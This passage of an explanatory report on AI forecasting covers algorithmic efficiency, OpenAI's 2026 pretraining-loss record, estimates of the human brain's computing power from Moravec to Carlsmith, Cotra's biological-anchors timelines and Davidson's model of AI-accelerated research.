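| Task time horizon | 2019–2025 | – | 3.5× |
| NanoGPT speedrun (training time) | from May 2024 | 33× | about 6× |

Efficiency is more likely to improve quickly where people have only recently started to optimise, since the easy improvements come first. The rate also depends on how much effort people put in. METR estimates that each one-percent speedup in the NanoGPT contest took about 16 hours of human work, much of it on ideas that failed.

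### The rate depends on the scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions had made training more efficient. Earlier work implied a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. The researchers removed the period's main innovations from small models one at a time and measured how much less efficient training became. Together these innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations, which they took from the literature, added less than another tenfold, for a total below a hundredfold.

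The researchers found most of the missing gain when they varied the size of the models. The transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM, and its advantage over the LSTM grew as computation increased. When the researchers extrapolated that trend to the large training runs of 2023, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers.

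The reason is that loss, a measure of prediction error, tends to fall as a power of training compute, and a better design can change the power. Take an invented case in which the old method's loss falls in proportion to C^−0.05 and the new one's to C^−0.06, with the two equally good at 10^18 FLOP. Beyond that point, the old method has to raise its compute to the power 1.2 to keep up:

**efficiency gain = (C ÷ 10^18)^0.2**

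The new method is 2.5 times as efficient as the old one at 10^20 FLOP and 25 times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP. A university group that tests it on small models would report a modest improvement, while a frontier developer would get a gain ten times as large. The gain grows by another factor of 1.6 each time the developer makes its training runs ten times larger, even if the method stays the same.

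This makes a single yearly multiplier hard to interpret. Over eleven years, a hundredfold gain is a factor of 1.5 a year, while a 22,000-fold gain is a factor of 2.5, so progress for small models may have been much slower than the usual figure. The faster rate at the frontier came partly from running the transformer, a 2017 invention, on ever larger clusters, and that part of the gain would stop if training runs stopped growing. The 22,000-fold estimate depends on extrapolating small experiments across many orders of magnitude, so the share of progress that came from scale is uncertain. But the experiments are good evidence against the assumption that an improvement reduces computation by the same factor at every model size.

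### Effective compute

The yearly growth in effective compute is the growth in compute multiplied by the growth in algorithmic efficiency. At the Astral Codex Ten rates of 3.6 times a year for compute and 3.0 for algorithms, a new run is as good as one using last year's methods with about 10.7 times last year's compute. After two years, the developer has 13 times the compute and methods that are 9 times as efficient, so its effective compute has grown about 115-fold. With Epoch AI's newer figure of 5 for compute, effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

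The multiplication describes past growth at the frontier reasonably well. It is less reliable as a guide to what happens if one factor changes, because the factors are connected. Larger runs raise the value of some algorithms, and researchers need chips to find new ones. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, computation spent on experiments is the only input to algorithmic progress:

**growth rate of algorithms = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of experimental compute**

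Here λ reflects how much extra experiments help, and β reflects how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If experimental compute grows half as fast, algorithms improve half as fast. The paper uses this form partly for simplicity, and it rules out by assumption a case that others take seriously, in which AI researchers speed up algorithmic progress without more chips.

### OpenAI's loss record

Ho and colleagues' data end in 2023, and developers have since kept most of their methods and results private. In November 2026, OpenAI published an unusual record of its own progress. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Loss is the average surprise at each token of a text that the model has not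 seen:

**loss = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)**

Loss is also called log-perplexity. OpenAI measured it on its own internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a 2026 model that began solving open problems in mathematics scored about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a typical probability of 37% and the 2026 model gave it 47%. Loss cannot reach zero, because some of the text is unpredictable, and nobody knows how low it can go.

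In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's record of 13 models, leaving out an internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Under ordinary scaling laws, steady growth in effective compute should produce slightly smaller falls each year, so a sharp acceleration needs an explanation.

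The ratio is so large partly because the earlier line is nearly flat. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Some of the flatness may be an artefact of OpenAI changing its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer packs more text into each token, each token is harder to predict and the later models look worse than they are. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, though OpenAI concedes that the test set is small. Microsoft has since scored its MAI-2 base model on the same data with the same tokenizer and got 0.819, also well below GPT-4's level.

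### Algorithms or compute?

The loss record does not show how much of the improvement came from better algorithms and how much from larger training runs, because OpenAI did not publish the training compute for each model. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that loss scaled as compute to the power −0.05, so a tenfold increase in compute cut it by about 11%. If the same held for OpenAI's code, reducing the loss from 0.90 to 0.76 would take about 30 times as much effective compute. Two years of compute growth at 5 times a year would supply nearly all of that, as would about three years of algorithmic progress at 3 times a year with no increase in compute. This estimate is rough because the exponent comes from older models and web text, and the true figure could be much larger than 30 if the loss has a high floor.

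Compute probably explains a large part of the fall. OpenAI had been short of chips. Transformer cites an estimate by Epoch AI's Josh You that the company had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have tied up at least 200,000 of them. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than the model before it. The pseudonymous forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI then caught up all at once, by fixing the problems it had with large runs, applying two years of accumulated research, and scaling up quickly on chips it already had. That would bend the curve sharply even if the underlying rate of discovery had not changed.

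OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. It says AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models, and that a surge of AI discoveries in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. In METR's tests on the NanoGPT speedrun earlier in 2026, AI made only small contributions. With up to $10,000 to spend on each run, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 improved the program by about 1% and 1.5%, respectively. The program was already highly optimised, which left little room for improvement, and both models are now several releases old.

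Loss also does not reflect progress made after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author on the 2020 paper, replied to OpenAI with his company's loss curve. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve problems and write code. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures he used for OpenAI's models, alongside their scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index.

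| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the capability score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score. A measure based on loss would therefore show almost no algorithmic progress in the years when OpenAI developed its reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer.

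The reverse happened in 2026, when loss broke its trend and two broader capability indices did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a possible explanation from METR, which is that models differ in how well they use many output tokens. Loss measures the prediction of one token at a time, so it would not reflect this difference. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and until someone tests it, the sevenfold figure is best read as a change in pretraining at one company. It doesn't show that algorithmic progress as a whole has become seven times faster.

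### The cost of training and the price of use

Better algorithms and cheaper chips both lower the cost of training a model of fixed ability. If algorithms cut the cost 3-fold a year and chips cut it 1.49-fold, it falls about 4.5-fold a year in total. A model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $22 million in a year and $5 million in two. A developer that rented H100s in 2026 saved much less, because rental prices rose.

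IT之家 also reports that Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. A training run below 10^26 FLOP uses less than a fifth of the computation for Grok 4, and would have cost less than $100 million at Grok 4's estimated price per FLOP.

The price of using a model of fixed ability tends to fall faster. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) compiled current and past prices for running AI models on standard tests, and found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. To isolate how much algorithms contributed, they looked only at open models, which any company can host, so competition keeps profit margins low. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a factor of about 3 a year. Much of this comes from smaller, cheaper models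 matching the scores of older, larger ones.

The price of a given score on a single test can fall much further. According to Genbeta's *Hace un año, ChatGPT logró algo*, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles, at about $4,500 per puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle, almost 390 times cheaper. The starting price was unusually high because OpenAI had the earlier model attempt each puzzle many times, so this fall is a poor guide to the usual yearly rate.

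Prices per token can also mislead, because a reasoning model may generate thousands of tokens where an older one generated fifty. The price of a completed task is a better measure, and it may not fall for the most advanced models. *The Price of Progress* notes that much of the recent improvement on advanced tests has required more expensive models. Customers who always want the best model may therefore pay more, even as any given level of ability gets much cheaper each year.

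## How much computing the human brain does

Since the 1970s, forecasters have tried to estimate how many FLOP/s a computer would need to perform tasks as well as a human brain. Published estimates range from 10^12 to above 10^18 operations per second, and the most influential in AI forecasting is 10^15 FLOP/s. Copying the brain's biology in detail would take far more computing than matching its performance.

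### Scaling up from the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec became interested in how much computing the brain does through his work on robot vision. In the early 1970s, his laboratory's mainframe was far too slow for even simple stereo vision in real time. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough and the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that he first estimated the brain's computing speed at about 10^12 operations per second, by comparing its switching operations with those of computer circuits.

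He later used the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had written programs that did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the calculation. The retina reports edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second, and a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection:

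**1,000,000 points × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second**

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so scaling up by volume gives 10^14 instructions per second. In the 1980s, Moravec had scaled up by the number of neurons instead and got 10^13. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. Two reasonable ways of scaling therefore give answers that differ tenfold. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, calls the step from retina to brain a "risky extrapolation".

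Moravec also checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked at the equivalent of 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, about a thirtieth of his estimate for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with only one-thirtieth efficiency. But he had no separate evidence for that fraction, so the check adds little support for his estimate.

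Moravec's figure of 10^14 instructions per second works out to only 1,000 per second for each of the brain's 10^11 neurons. He thought this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His figure instead assumes efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

### The early dates

Moravec's dates depended on how much he thought someone would pay. In 1974 he imagined an Apollo-scale project that could connect a million chips within ten years for a few billion dollars. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10^13 operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030. In 1999 he predicted that robots with human intellectual abilities would arrive by 2040.

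Moravec's 2010 date was for a fast enough supercomputer, while his 2040 date was for a working machine that could also move about and handle objects. Some later writers mistakenly treat the second date as a revision of the first. His date for a fast enough personal computer hardly changed. In 2004 he still expected one by about 2030, despite having raised the requirement tenfold, because computing costs had been falling faster than before.

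The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil started from a higher number. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, puts the brain at 10^16 calculations per second, enough to reproduce the function of every brain region. Simulating the important details of every neuron and connection would take more:

**10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections × 10^2 signals per second × 10^3 calculations = 10^19 per second**

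Using the lower figure, Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of one brain around 2023. In O'Keefe's *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* (2013), he said he had consistently predicted a functioning artificial brain for 2029. His better-known date, 2045, is for the "singularity", when he expects machine intelligence to transform society. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* interprets that date as mostly an extrapolation of hardware, plus a guess at how much machine computation would cause such a disruption. In 2024 Kurzweil lowered his estimate of the brain's computing power to 10^14 but barely changed his dates.

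Epoch AI's price record allows a rough check on the predicted hardware dates. At the start of 2023, $1,000 spent on AI chips bought about 3.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, nearly 300 times less than Kurzweil had predicted. His formula had computing per dollar doubling about once a year between 2005 and 2023, while the measured growth for AI chips is a factor of 1.35 to 1.49 a year. By the end of 2025, $1,000 bought about 9 × 10^13 FLOP/s, close to the 10^14 that Moravec had expected in cheap machines in the 2020s. This match is only approximate because a 16-bit operation on an AI chip is not the same as an instruction on a 1990s computer.

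### Carlsmith's four methods

The most thorough review is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four estimation methods. The review covers only cognitive tasks, so it leaves out whatever else a robot needs for physical work.

Carlsmith gives most weight to counting the signals that pass between neurons. His shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), assumes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each carrying 0.1 to 1 spikes a second. The simplest models of a spike's effect on the receiving neuron take about 1 FLOP per spike, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the real effect is more complicated.

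| | Synapses | Spikes per second | FLOP per spike | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10^14 | 0.1 | 1 | 10^13 |
| Middle | 3 × 10^14 | 0.3 | 10 | about 10^15 |
| High | 10^15 | 1 | 100 | 10^17 |

A model must also compute when each neuron fires. At 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, 10^11 neurons need another 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, which at most doubles the upper end. Kurzweil's estimate of 10^19 uses the same 10^14 connections as the low row, but it is higher because he assumed 100 signals per second through each connection and 1,000 calculations per signal.

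The count leaves out learning and the brain's slower chemical signals. Carlsmith expects both to fit within the same range, partly because synapses change more slowly than neurons fire. He notes that more computing would be needed if a model has to update every synapse at each small time step, whether or not a spike arrives. Scaling up from one neural network that imitates a single neuron in detail could give 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain. But neurons are noisy and often do the same work as their neighbours, so modelling each one may be unnecessary. Carlsmith finds the arguments for a lower figure more convincing.

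Another approach, following Moravec, takes the computing needed to do the job of one part of the brain that computers can already match and scales it up to the whole brain. Carlsmith objects that the retina does more than detect edges and movement; for example, it also anticipates motion and adapts to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more accurately suggest 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina alone, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. The brain is between 10^3 and 10^6 times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, synapses, mass, volume or energy use. Moravec's retina figure then gives 10^12 to 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain, while the neural networks give 10^16 to 10^20, so this approach does little to narrow the range.

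Comparing the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes, with an image-recognition network gives a lower estimate. Such a network needs about 10^9 FLOP per image, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so matching them takes about 10^10 FLOP/s. The visual cortex contains 1–10% of the brain's neurons, so if the network did everything the visual cortex does, the whole brain would need only 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s. But the visual cortex also contributes to movement, prediction and learning, and the networks of 2020 made errors that people do not make, so the true figure is higher by an unknown amount.

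Physics may set an upper limit on the brain's computing. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit takes a minimum amount of energy, so one joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bits at room temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, which limits it to roughly 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. If the brain's equivalent of one FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can do the equivalent of at most 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks matching the brain is unlikely to require more than this but does not consider the argument conclusive. One gap is that a computer might need many FLOP to imitate a physical process that erases few bits.

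The last method compares how fast information moves inside brains and computers. Carlsmith discusses it only briefly and did not check its estimates. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* uses a supercomputer benchmark, traversed edges per second (TEPS), which measures how quickly a machine can follow links through a large network. If each spike that crosses a synapse counts as one link followed, the brain follows 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 links a second. The fastest supercomputers of the time were within a factor of ten of the brain's rate, and matching it would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour.

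After weighing all four methods, Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software. He puts the chance of needing more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%. These are personal judgements, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

The estimate is an amount of computing that would be enough, not the minimum needed. Carlsmith compares it to counting the bricks in the only bridge one has ever seen. That many bricks can make a bridge, but a better design might use far fewer.

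### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Newer estimates are mostly higher because they count more of the brain's processes. In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Sharma (2026) uses a central value of 10^16 FLOP/s, within a range of 10^15 to 10^17. The low end counts only spikes crossing synapses. The estimate rises when it includes processing in dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives and combines its signals, and rises further with slower influences, such as chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond and the activity of glia, brain cells that are not neurons. Carlsmith considered most of these processes but doubted that reproducing them would add much to the total. Sharma's range comes from earlier literature, so it is not new evidence against the lower figure.

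Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, get much higher numbers because they count information held in the exact timing of spikes. They simulated small clusters of neurons in which spikes keep circulating, and found that slightly different starting times led to different repeating patterns. If each pattern can store a memory, the brain could hold up to 7.48 × 10^18 bytes, thousands of times the largest earlier estimate they cite. They then converted the brain's activity into FLOP/s in two ways. Counting the output of each spike gives at most 1.72 × 10^18, and counting the memory the brain can work on each second gives at most 6.24 × 10^18.

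The evidence for these maximums is weak. Some of the key simulations involved only five or ten neurons, while the brain has 86 billion. Ma and Guo calculate that performing 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s would take at least 2.37 watts under Landauer's principle, compared with the roughly 3 watts that the brain uses for computing and communication. They take the closeness of the two numbers as support for their estimate, but it shows only that Landauer's principle does not rule out that estimate or any lower one.

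### Whether FLOP/s is the right unit

A brain does not do floating-point arithmetic. Moravec estimated that a person doing general-purpose calculation performs less than one instruction per second. Ma and Guo conclude that neuroscience needs a different measure of the brain's computing power. On this view, FLOP/s cannot meaningfully measure what a brain does.

Carlsmith accepts that the question of equivalence is badly posed, so he asks how many FLOP per second would be enough for a program to match the brain, much as one might ask how many bricks would be enough for a bridge that does the same job as a steel one. Such a program has to perform some number of FLOP each second, whatever the brain itself is doing. This seems a good answer to the objection, though it doesn't make the number easier to find.

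A more practical objection is that FLOP/s leaves out memory and data movement, which often limit real computers. Carlsmith agrees, and gives the example of a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich. Storing the strengths of its synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes, more than the computer had, so the program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith's figures assume sufficient memory and communication, so they aren't enough on their own to establish that a particular machine could match a brain.

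### One chip and one brain

Nvidia's H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s, so by Carlsmith's central estimate one chip does as much arithmetic as one brain. The newer B200 is roughly twice as fast. (Nvidia advertises a 16-bit speed about double that, which the chip can reach only when it can skip half the numbers.) The table below shows how many H100s each estimate requires and the cost of renting them at $3 an hour each, about the price in August 2026.

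| Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s | H100s at peak | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapse count, low | 10^13 | 0.01 | $0.03 |
| Carlsmith's central figure | 10^15 | 1 | $3 |
| Central value in 2026 paper | 10^16 | 10 | $30 |
| Synapse count, high | 10^17 | 100 | $300 |
| Timing of spikes, maximum | 6.24 × 10^18 | 6,240 | $19,000 |
| Less than 10% chance of needing more | 10^21 | 1,000,000 | $3 million |

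If the chips run at 40% of their peak speed, each chip count and rent is 2.5 times as high. Even then, 10^15 FLOP/s costs about $7.50 an hour, which is less than many people earn, but 10^17 FLOP/s would cost more than almost any employee.

The brain is still well ahead of AI chips in energy efficiency and memory. Sharma assumes that AI hardware in real use performs about 10^12 FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, 10^15 FLOP/s takes 1,000 watts, which is 50 times what the brain uses, and 10^17 FLOP/s takes 5,000 times what the brain uses. Moravec allowed one byte of memory for each of 10^14 synapses. A B200 reads 8 × 10^12 bytes a second, so it would need more than 12 seconds to read all those bytes once, and its memory is far too small to hold them. A single chip can therefore match the central estimate for the brain's arithmetic, but it cannot run a model with as many parameters as the brain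 has synapses.

### From running costs to training costs

Computers fast enough for most of these estimates were already on sale in 2020. Nvidia's V100 chip offered about 10^14 FLOP/s for around $10,000, so ten of them, for about $100,000, reached Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, performed 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, more than the top of his main range. Human-level AI still didn't exist, because nobody had a program that could use this speed to do what a brain does.

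Moravec and Kurzweil both knew that hardware alone would not be enough. Moravec expected developers to improve their programs step by step as computers got faster, much as evolution had improved nervous systems. Kurzweil expected engineers to learn how the brain works and copy its principles. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he says most observers accepted his hardware forecast, and that the software was more controversial.

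Developers now create such software mainly by training it, which takes far more computation than running it once. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one image but took about 10^19 to train. With the computation used to train it, the network could classify ten images a second for about three years. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing about 5 million games against itself.

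Moravec partly anticipated this in 1998. He suggested that robot makers would train their programs on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one inside each robot, then copy the result into every machine they sold. But he thought nobody would devote a $20 million computer to imitating one person when so many people were available. Copying undermines that argument, because a developer can spread the cost of one training run over millions of users. xAI spent an estimated $500 million on Grok 4, 25 times the price he considered too high.

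Forecasters therefore stopped asking when a cheap computer would be as fast as a brain and began asking when a developer could afford to train a system that matches one. Cotra's forecast, which draws on Carlsmith's work, uses the brain's FLOP/s as one input to an estimate of how much computation training would take, rather than as the requirement itself.

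## From a brain estimate to a training requirement and a date

Cotra estimated when a developer could first afford to train a "transformative model", a single model whose copies would together change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A model that did no physical work could qualify by speeding up scientific research, if that raised economic growth enough.

Cotra made six estimates of how many FLOP the training would take with 2020 algorithms. She derived these estimates, known as biological anchors, from biology and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

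| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short tasks | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium tasks | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long tasks | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor | – | 10% |

These figures come from Cotra's report, and some later summaries differ from it. For example, Astral Codex Ten puts the evolution anchor at 10^45 FLOP, and a 2022 summary by Epoch AI gives the short and long neural-network anchors weights of 15% and 20%.

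### One lifetime, or all of evolution

The lifetime anchor treats growing up as a training run. A person takes about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity. At Cotra's central estimate for the brain, that comes to:

**10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP**

This is only about three times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Cotra thought it was far too low and multiplied it by 1,000, a factor she called somewhat arbitrary. One reason was that AI models need much more experience than people do. GPT-3 was trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, practised for about 10,000 lifetimes. Another was that babies start with abilities that evolution gave them, such as a sensitivity to faces and perhaps to language.

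The result, 10^27 FLOP, still seemed too low to Cotra. Training AlphaStar had taken about 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million. She reasoned that if a somewhat larger run could transform the economy, some company would already have paid for it. She therefore ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP and assigned less probability to those between 10^23 and 10^27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to 10^28 FLOP.

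For the evolution anchor, Cotra added up the computation in all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons, roughly 600 million years ago. She assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any time:

**10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s each × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP**

Nematodes matter because there are so many of them that, by these estimates, they together perform about 10^25 FLOP/s today, slightly more than all human brains combined.

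Cotra thought there was about a 90% chance that 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough. AlphaStar plays a complex game well, yet its whole training run used less computation than this estimate assigns to one second of evolution. Evolution also wasn't optimised to save computation, since population sizes depended on food and space. But 10^41 is a less secure upper limit than it looks, because it counts only the computation in nervous systems. A developer who had to repeat evolution would also need to simulate the animals' environment, which could add many orders of magnitude.

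### Multiplying out a neural-network anchor

The three neural-network anchors carry 65% of the weight. For these, Cotra assumed that a transformative model would resemble the networks of 2020, only much larger, and estimated its training compute as a product:

**training compute = FLOP per second × seconds per example × number of examples**

The seconds here are "subjective", meaning each is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, however fast the chips run.

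Cotra set the first factor at 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. This is ten times her central estimate for the brain, because engineers' designs are often less efficient than evolved ones. Existing networks suggested about one parameter for every 30 FLOP per second, which gives 3 × 10^14 parameters, close to the number of synapses in a brain. The number of training examples then follows from a rule based on earlier models:

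**examples = 1,700 × parameters^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10^14**

That is about two examples per parameter. In the long-task version, each example lasts about one subjective year, or 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so the total is:

**10^16 × 3.2 × 10^7 × 6.5 × 10^14 ≈ 2 × 10^38 FLOP**

Cotra's median for this anchor is 10^38. She combined whole probability distributions, not just their central values, so the two numbers need not match exactly. The gap is wider for short tasks, where the same multiplication gives 2 × 10^32 and her median is 10^31.

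### How long is one example?

Cotra's largest source of uncertainty was the length of an example, which she calls the effective horizon. This is how long a model has to act before its trainers can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review by Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, contrasts a slot machine, which shows the result in a second, with a new company, where the result may take ten years.

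Short horizons run from one second to 17 minutes, medium ones from 17 minutes to about 12 days, and long ones from there up to 32 years. The midpoints are 32 seconds, 8.8 hours and one year. Each step up makes training examples a thousand times longer, so training compute also rises roughly a thousandfold.

Cotra's case for long horizons starts from the fact that people learn new skills from far less experience than AI models need. She thought a transformative model would have to learn about as efficiently as people do. Evolution presumably selected for this ability over generations lasting months or years. If trainers had to do something similar, they might need to watch two models learn for months before they could tell which learned better.

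There may be ways around this. A model can imitate experts, or people can reward behaviour they expect to be useful later, much as parents praise children for doing homework. Cotra also suggested training a model on short steps of reasoning and chaining those steps to solve longer problems, which is roughly how today's reasoning models work.

In practice, training would probably mix horizons, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mix. Suppose the horizons run from one second to a billion seconds in tenfold steps, and each step takes a fixed share of the examples left over from the step before. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%.

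The genome anchor keeps the long horizon but uses far fewer parameters. The human genome holds about 7.5 × 10^8 bytes, and evolution produced the human brain by selecting among genomes, not among all possible brains. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design a network that compact. She estimated that training a model to learn new video games as fast as a person would cost about $200 million with an ordinary network, but only $2–3 million if a genome's worth of parameters were enough. Several groups had tried to build such a model and none had succeeded by 2020, which she took as some evidence against the anchor.

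### Turning the requirement into a date

Cotra then projected how much computation the largest training run could use. She assumed that $1 would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025 and that this amount would double every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years until it hit 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, which would grow 3% a year. Better algorithms would halve the training requirement every 2 to 3.5 years until they had cut it by a factor of 100 to 100,000, depending on the anchor.

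The table applies a simplified version of these assumptions to the median for medium tasks. It uses a 2020 US GDP of $21 trillion and halves the requirement every two years from 2020, up to a thousandfold reduction.

| Year | FLOP per dollar | Largest budget | FLOP affordable | FLOP required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 × 10^17 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^33 |
| 2035 | 6 × 10^18 | $32 billion | 2 × 10^29 | 2 × 10^32 |
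| 2045 | 1 × 10^20 | $440 billion | 5 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^31 |
| 2050 | 4 × 10^20 | $510 billion | 2 × 10^32 | 3 × 10^31 |

The developer can afford the run from about 2044. A single requirement gives a single date, but each anchor is a wide distribution of possible requirements. The probability for a given year is the weighted share of those requirements that the largest budget could cover by then:

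**P(year) = Σ weight of anchor × P(FLOP required ≤ FLOP affordable)**

The summed probability of transformative AI is about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. It passes 50% in 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. It can't exceed 90% this century because she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive before 2100 if every anchor was too low.

### How far the inputs move the result

Cotra published the report as a draft, and in *Draft report on AI timelines* she describes its numbers as still in flux. She also ran the model with cautious and aggressive inputs. According to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, the median moved to 2090 with the cautious inputs and to 2040 with the aggressive ones.

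Other people tried their own inputs. Alexander changed the weights, cut the spending limit to 0.1% of GDP and slowed the fall in chip prices, but assumed faster algorithmic progress, and the median moved only to about 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, expected much lower spending. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares their forecasts with Cotra's inputs, and with their median values the model gives about a 20% chance by 2050. Marius Hobbhahn's changes in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* instead brought the date forward, to a median of 2030 or earlier for AGI.

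The spread among these results is wider than Cotra's probabilities suggest. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* attributes this to her using single values for the growth rates, although she gave the compute requirement a full probability distribution. If prices or algorithms might improve much faster or slower than she assumed, very early and very late dates should both get more probability.

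### Davidson's extension

Cotra's model doesn't account for AI speeding up its own development. Tom Davidson included this effect in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. He defined AGI as AI that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks, which excludes physical work. Like Cotra, he estimated how much compute would have been enough to train such a system with 2020 algorithms, and his median was 10^36 FLOP.

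Davidson then added automation. As *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains, he divided research on AI software and hardware into many tasks, and AI takes over more of them as effective compute grows. People can then concentrate on the remaining tasks, so algorithms and chips improve faster. This makes effective compute grow faster, which lets AI take over still more tasks.

How quickly this happens depends largely on what Davidson calls the effective FLOP gap:

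**effective FLOP gap = effective compute to train AI for 100% of cognitive tasks ÷ effective compute to train AI for 20% of them**

A hypothetical 10,000-fold gap in effective compute would take a developer a little over seven years to cross if effective compute grew 3.6 times a year, about the rate that Cotra and Davidson both expected. If automated research raised the growth to tenfold a year, it would take four years. Assuming a training requirement of 10^36 FLOP, Davidson put the chance of crossing the gap in his model in under three years at about 30%, and in under ten years at about 70%. With a requirement of 10^31 FLOP, those chances rose to about 70% and 90%.

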